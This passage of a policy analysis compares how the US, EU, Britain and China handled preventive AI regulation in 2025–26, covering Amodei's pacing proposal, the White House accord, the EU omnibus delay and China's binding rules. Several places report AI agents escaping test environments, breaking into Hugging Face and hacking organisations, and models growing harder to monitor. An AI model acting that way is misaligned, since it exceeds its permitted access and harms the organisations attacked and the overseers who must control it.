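2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

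These steps get harder in the order that the theory of two-level games would predict. A company can take the first without anyone else's agreement. The second needs the agreement of its rivals and the American government, and the third also needs China's. The second step could work without the third only if the American lead is long enough to allow some delay, as Parrack argues it is.

Among competitors, Altman and Hassabis backed the idea, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated that they agreed, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers slowed AI development.

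### How Trump, Sacks and Johnson replied

Trump denied that AI was dangerous and opposed slowing it down. On 14 September he called the fears "a hoax" in a live phone call with Huang at a conference in Los Angeles, and told reporters during a trip to Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." On social media, he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He was assuming that the rules would ruin their companies, but a company has much less to fear if it expects its rivals to slow down too.

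David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, didn't deny that the models might be dangerous. He wrote that if unreleased models were that frightening, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected them of wanting rules that would handicap newer rivals, and pointed out that the companies would face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

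Sacks was partly right, since Anthropic later delayed its next training run by six weeks without anyone's permission. If fear of liability helps explain the companies' caution, the law is also working as intended. But his reply leaves out competition. A company may refuse to slow down alone even if it would gladly do so with others, as in the middle range of risk that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

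Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the argument about foreign rivalry most directly. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reports his warning that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI development. The same day, Johnson said that Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium", according to Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. Neither Amodei nor the employees had asked for a moratorium, and Amodei writes explicitly in his essay that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

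Trump's reply would no longer be convincing if a disaster showed the danger was real, and neither would Johnson's if China agreed to slow down too. Sacks's reply depends on whether companies can afford to slow down alone and whether the law lets them slow down together.

### Why competitors could not just agree to slow down

An AI company may slow down on its own, but American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict what they supply. An agreement to improve their models more slowly could break that rule, even if the motive was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

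The companies had reason to worry, because people harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the possible expense of their paying subscribers. Competitors may lobby together for a law that slows them all, but they can't safely agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

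Companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Some senators had also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

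Sacks told the companies to slow down individually, the administration was hostile to letting them do it together, and Johnson didn't want Congress to order it. That left each company with the option of slowing down alone, which competition discourages most.

The suspicion that leading laboratories would use a slowdown to shield themselves from competition has some basis. If three of them each spent $30 billion a year on research and agreed to cut it by a third, each would save $10 billion and keep its place relative to the other two, while customers would get weaker models than they otherwise would have. Whether the agreement also protected the leaders from newcomers would depend on its terms. Newcomers would catch up sooner if they could continue at full speed, but would have much less chance of overtaking the leaders if the limit applied to everyone. A court or regulator would therefore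 have to examine an agreement's terms before deciding whose interests it served.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of the technology industry, shares Sacks's suspicion but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf objects to the industry regulating itself, so a law with penalties would largely address his concern.

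### What the accord requires and leaves out

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

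The table compares the accord with what Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier.

| What Amodei proposed | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | An independent outside auditor or evaluator |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings of the companies to establish standards and best practices |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
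| Government requirements for other frontier companies | A remark that laws or regulations may eventually make sense |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing, though the United States and China had just agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal duty and gives no outsider the power to stop a model. It also relies on people with conflicts of interest, because each company hires its own auditor and company directors answer to shareholders. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2007–08. They earned their fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top grades to many securities that later failed.

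The accord's signatories disagreed about what it committed them to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks wasn't a signatory, but his remark probably reflects how much of the administration saw the accord. Huang, a chip seller who dismissed the risks, could sign it beside the industry's leading advocate of slowing down because it required so little speed from anyone.

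Trump announced a task force on 4 October to follow up the accord. Its stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, and Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic. The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

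The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the requirement to hire an auditor before any auditing had begun.

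The dates give a rough measure of Reddy's Lagging Brake. The first deadline falls 163 days, or more than five months, after OpenAI's disclosure. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two that broke into Hugging Face, before the companies have to hire their auditors.

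### Why the White House moved part of the way

Public alarm can explain the timing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections. The accord suited a campaign because the president could show it off on the White House driveway with company heads standing behind him.

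But alarm does not explain the accord's contents well. More than half of the public favoured slowing down, and the accord does nothing to slow anyone. At the same event, Trump defended the rapid construction of data centres, which bothered many voters more than dangerous models did. The task force also set its deadlines a month after the election, when an accord made only for the campaign would have had little use. But the Democrats' victory kept up some pressure, so the timing does not rule out an electoral motive.

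The companies' requests explain the contents better. Amodei's essay included both outside evaluation and common standards, and the administration left out the part it had already resisted. The companies also had access to the president. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave a combined $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. Yet the requests alone didn't persuade the White House. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June. The employees published their statement in July, but Trump still responded to Amodei with scorn at first in September.

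The incidents had the clearest influence on the text. The companies promised to make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed models that went beyond their test environments. The incidents also concerned lawmakers who were independent of the companies. On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued by the lead sponsors of three state laws, called the incidents a "warning shot".

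However, a voluntary pledge doesn't require an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. President Biden obtained one from seven AI companies in July 2023, which included a promise of outside security testing before release. An administration that opposed safety rules later asked for a similar pledge. The incidents seem the most likely root cause, because they alarmed the public and gave the companies' requests much more weight. Most of the pledge's text then came from those requests, and the election made it urgent. This is a judgement about one case in which all three pressures grew together, so it is impossible to say whether any one of them would have been enough.

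### What rivalry prevented and what it did not

The dispute shows that rivalry does not rule out prevention. The president believed that whoever wins AI wins everything, yet still asked companies for internal controls and outside audits without a matching promise from China. Anthropic gave evaluators access to its work and delayed a training run while its competitors kept going. Even if the accord is too weak to count as prevention, the same administration imposed restrictions on Fable 5 that had real force, and it did so during the same race.

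It is easier to defend the narrower claim that governments in a race accept preventive measures only if those measures barely slow them down. Audits and board committees met that condition, but a limit on the rate of progress did not. Gan's model suggests that without such a limit, the accord will leave the race as fast as before. On the day of the signing, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

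Foreign rivalry does not fully explain what stopped a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei agreed that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He still asked for a law with speed limits. People can therefore agree that China must not build powerful AI first and disagree about whether the United States can slow down without falling behind.

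Several objections to the slowdown in September also had little to do with China. Sacks accused the companies of self-interest, and the administration rejected the antitrust exemption because it saw it as a way to shut out competitors. Both objections were about who would gain inside the United States. A Chinese promise to slow down would have answered Johnson's objection, but American companies would still have needed an exemption or a law before they could safely slow down together.

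## Whether the same pressures act in Europe, Britain and China

When Americans argued about slowing AI in 2026, their country led the race and was about to hold elections. If fear of a rival and domestic political pressure explain why governments put off preventing harm from AI, governments that face less of either should behave differently. The European Union has no developer near the front of the race. Britain's government had promised a law on frontier AI and had the votes to pass it, and China's leaders don't face competitive elections.

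### What the European Union delayed

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. It places heavier duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. Makers must assess the risks of these systems and make human oversight possible before selling them.

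Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones can show compliance by following a code of practice from July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes what following the code involves. Before putting a model on the market, a developer defines tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers also have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

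Under the race models, the EU has little reason to loosen these rules. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that is behind cuts safety because doing so could win it the race, but Europe's developers are too far behind to win that way. Yet in November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would delay part of the Act. The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law came into force in late July, about a week before the main duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

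| Duty | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |
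| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |

Delaying a duty can permanently exempt some systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling the same design without meeting them. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 would therefore be exempt until its maker significantly changed the design.

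Besides moving dates, the omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. It also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery, though the Commission has to write matching protections into the EU's machinery law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, underrates these changes and the exemption by dismissing the omnibus as "more cosmetic than real".

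### Why Brussels loosened its rules

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to work out which tests would satisfy a regulator. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026.

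This reason has nothing to do with a foreign rival. It is a good reason to move dates, but it doesn't explain why the omnibus also permanently narrowed a definition. Waiting may not solve the problem for AI agents, because *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that the technology is changing too fast for anyone to standardise it yet.

European leaders also wanted to help their companies compete. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness, and the omnibus was part of the response. The wider programme aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029. When ministers adopted the law, Marilena Raouna of Cyprus called it a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

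American officials and companies also pressed the EU to weaken its AI Act. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) described "intense pressure" from large technology companies and the US government. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a senior EU official admitted Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to the Act. Trump had already signed an order in February 2025 planning tariffs in response to foreign digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and in Paris the same month Vance had criticised European regulation. Meta and Alphabet warned that the Act defined high-risk AI too broadly.

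The omnibus kept the EU's rules on general-purpose models but delayed duties that would have fallen on thousands of European manufacturers, software firms, banks and employers. If American pressure had decided what to loosen, the rules on general-purpose models should have been loosened most, because most of the leading developers they cover are American. The EU instead mostly relaxed the rules that Europeans would have paid for and kept those that foreigners pay for, as we would expect from Wilson's account of costs and benefits.

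Another possible explanation is that legislators find it easier to postpone a rule than to withdraw one that companies already follow. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. American pressure may also have made the whole package more urgent without determining its contents.

France's change of mind in 2023 is better evidence that costs at home matter. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France had proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models. In June 2023 the French company Mistral, which builds such models, raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". By late 2023, about a year before Trump's re-election, France, Germany and Italy were opposing binding rules on these models and asking for self-regulation, so that European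 companies could take part in the "global race of AI". This example involves only one company, and the duties still ended up in the Act, but it suggests that a government's view of frontier rules can change once it has its own developer to protect.

So the EU loosened its rules because its leaders fear that European businesses will adopt AI too slowly and lose ground to American and Chinese ones, rather than because of the contest over frontier models. The omnibus serves the aim of faster adoption, which weaker tests for OpenAI or Anthropic would not advance.

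### Enforcing rules on companies abroad

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, far more than the $1 million per violation that California's SB 53 allows.

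The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On the day Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

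It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A regulator might argue that a developer's duty to manage risk begins before release if it later sells the model, but a company that never sold the model in Europe would have a strong defence.

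In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, researchers and campaigners point out another weakness: the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used. The Commission can demand documents, but it can fine a company for lying only if it detects the lie.

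In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse argues that the EU is committed to protecting people but controls very little of the technology. Its main leverage is access to a market of about 450 million people. That leverage works on a company that wants to sell a model in Europe, but not on one that uses a dangerous model only inside its American offices.

Europe's efforts to prevent harm from AI depend partly on American politics. The Financial Times reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that the midterms had weakened Trump's resistance. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time.

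### Britain's missing law

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. A British government with such a majority can pass almost any law, since no president can veto its laws and no court can strike them down. Britain also has no leading frontier company of its own, because Google owns the London-based DeepMind. If divided government and rivalry over frontier models were the main obstacles to preventing harm from AI, Britain should have passed its law quickly.

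The British government kept postponing its AI bill. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans, repeated the aim of legislating but didn't name a bill. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised a law within a year that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the government's AI safety institute into an independent body. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and according to press reports ministers delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June Kyle put it off for roughly another year, saying he wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. The government had still not published a bill by the end of 2025.

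Ministers had a strong economic reason to avoid upsetting Washington. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain. A frontier AI law would have regulated some of them, including Google and OpenAI. As Lindblom's theory would predict, the companies didn't have to threaten to leave, because the government could see what it might lose. Staying close to Washington didn't guarantee good relations, though. In December, because of wider trade disputes, the United States suspended the technology agreement it had signed during the visit.

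The copyright plan created a different obstacle, because musicians, authors and publishers were fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission. Both they and the AI companies were well organised and had a lot of money at stake. Ministers decided to cover copyright and tests for dangerous models in one bill. This might have won the bill more supporters, but it also gave more people a reason to object, and the tests had to wait until the copyright dispute was settled.

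Labour kept another promise from the same sentence of its manifesto, to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. In June 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent. The EU made a similar choice a year later, when the law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make these images. The EU ban followed a scandal over images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. These bans can prevent serious harm, and they place little burden on frontier developers. They also address a harm with identifiable victims, the kind that voters are most likely to notice.

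Britain has instead relied on its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests models that companies agree to share before release. These tests can help prevent harm by finding flaws that a developer missed. But companies can stop sharing their models, and the institute was not set up with legal power to block the release of a model it considers dangerous.

Britain fits poorly with the claim that a foreign rival causes governments to neglect prevention, because its ministers were worried about an ally and about growth. The usual explanation for slow law-making in the United States, that too many people can block a bill, doesn't fit Britain either. Its case does support the argument that governments dislike regulating companies whose investment they want, even after promising voters they would do it.

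### China's binding rules

Elections can't discourage prevention in China as Healy and Malhotra found they do in the United States, and companies there can't fund a campaign to remove a politician who regulates them. If elections and lobbying were the main obstacle, we would expect China to prevent more harm than the United States does, whereas if rivalry were, we would expect it to have dropped its strictest rules as the AI race intensified. China has kept and extended its binding rules, but has aimed them mostly at harms other than catastrophe.

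China's 2023 rules require developers to register their models and require a security assessment before a chatbot reaches the public. Zhang and colleagues report that a model's answers must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into 31 categories of risk, from political content to unreliable service. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it gives developers concrete criteria to test against.

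Under the 2024 technical guidance on which the standard builds, the developer tests the model on a sample of questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

Chinese officials already know how to set a refusal threshold and make companies meet it before release, but they designed theirs mainly to control content. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a model refuses to help make a pathogen, much as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

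Since September 2025 Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file. The labels help against fraud and fake news and help the authorities trace rumours. Like the chatbot rules, they do little about a model that can attack a computer network.

To prevent catastrophic harm from AI, China relies mostly on guidance and company promises. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks, but companies don't have to follow it. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack, but it hasn't published the results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise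 Concordia AI have proposed red lines for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Crossing one could stop a model's release or further development. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory.

China has also put off a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025 without giving a detailed reason. Officials may have wanted to avoid burdening an industry that had just impressed the world with DeepSeek, or to test narrower rules before combining them in a single law. Those narrower rules stayed in force, so the delay removed no existing duties.

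### How China weighs growth, control and safety

The Communist Party depends on economic growth for much of its support, and it fears political speech that it can't control. The 2023 rules reflect both concerns. They apply to services for the public in China, so a chatbot that millions of people might ask about politics has to pass an assessment. The rules exempt companies that only develop a model or use it internally, such as a factory using a similar model.

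The exemption that helps factories leaves a gap in frontier safety. A Chinese laboratory could run agents in its own offices without the assessment, even agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. The EU's exemption for testing leaves much the same gap, though Brussels and Beijing wrote their rules for quite different reasons. Both governments designed their rules for products that reach the public, but some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing.

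Risse observes that China's digital laws protect people only as long as this doesn't conflict with national security and social stability, which in practice mean party control. Local governments also compete to show that they lead in technology and serve the central government's plans, so local officials have reasons to hurry AI development even without an election to win.

The leadership has nevertheless treated AI as a possible source of disaster. In February 2025 it added AI security to the National Emergency Response Plan, which also covers earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April Xi told the Politburo to set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Under guidance from that September, incidents are sorted into ten categories and four levels of severity, and companies are asked to monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

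Most of this is preparation for responding to a disaster. The four phases of China's emergency system are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to a building code, which prevents fires, and response to a fire escape, which helps people survive them. They want the first two phases to include tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards that companies specify in advance. Until regulators require these, the plan will be better at organising officials after a disaster than at keeping a dangerous model off the market.

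An authoritarian government may still find it easier than a democratic one to prepare for such a disaster, because it doesn't have to persuade voters to pay for it. But it also has fewer ways to find out that its preparations are poor. In a democracy, journalists, opposition parties and courts can expose a failure, whereas a Chinese official who reports one may be punished for causing alarm. China's binding rules show that a government can require testing before release despite rivalry with the United States, but not that a government without elections will test for the right things.

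### What international bodies agree on

The race between the United States and China can make disagreement over AI seem more widespread than it is. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents that international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, NATO and the African Union, produced over a decade. The bodies had similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection, security cooperation and help for workers, although the research team had expected the rivalry to split them into camps.

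The bodies disagree about methods, such as how to make AI decisions transparent. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasises leaving the final say to human officials. The South-East Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov argues that governments can cooperate by recognising each other's methods as equivalent, without adopting the same rules.

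This is useful evidence that rivalry doesn't block all cooperation. But international bodies usually publish only what their members can accept, so their documents will contain more agreement than their members' policies do. A government can also promise accountability for automated decisions without worrying that a rival will overtake it. The shared priorities leave out the hardest cases, such as limits on training and the pace of development, where one country could gain by cheating.

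The EU's code, California's SB 53 and China's governance framework all cover frontier AI, and all name weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers. Governments that trust each other very little have therefore identified much the same risks. If they recognised each other's tests, a developer could test a model once for several markets, though someone would still have to check that the tests were equally strict.

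### Four governments compared

Britain and China suggest that prevention can be weak without foreign rivalry, and that states can impose binding duties despite it. Concern about growth appears in Europe, Britain, China and the United States, where Trump, within days of returning to office in January 2025, revoked a duty to report safety tests to the government.

The duties that survived tended to fall on foreign companies, cost little, or protect something the government already cared about. The EU kept its rules for developers, most of which are foreign, California kept its disclosure requirements, and China kept its control of political content. Four cases are too few to prove this pattern, especially since American pressure affected both Britain and the EU.

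| | Foreign pressure | Domestic pressure | Preventive duties kept | Duties delayed or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | American threats over digital rules; fear of falling behind the United States and China | Businesses' complaints about cost; late standards | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models, with large fines | High-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months; a proposed law on AI liability |
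| Britain | Wish to stay close to Washington and attract American investment | Growth plans; dispute over copyright | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | Binding rules for frontier developers, with no bill published by the end of 2025 |
| China | Rivalry with the United States; limits on access to chips | Growth; party control; competition between local governments | Assessment and registration of public chatbots; content labels | A general AI law; tests for catastrophic risk remain voluntary |
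| United States | Rivalry with China | Industry lobbying and dependence on AI investment, against growing public alarm | State duties to publish safety plans and report incidents | Federal reporting of safety tests; California's proposed ban on unreasonably dangerous releases |
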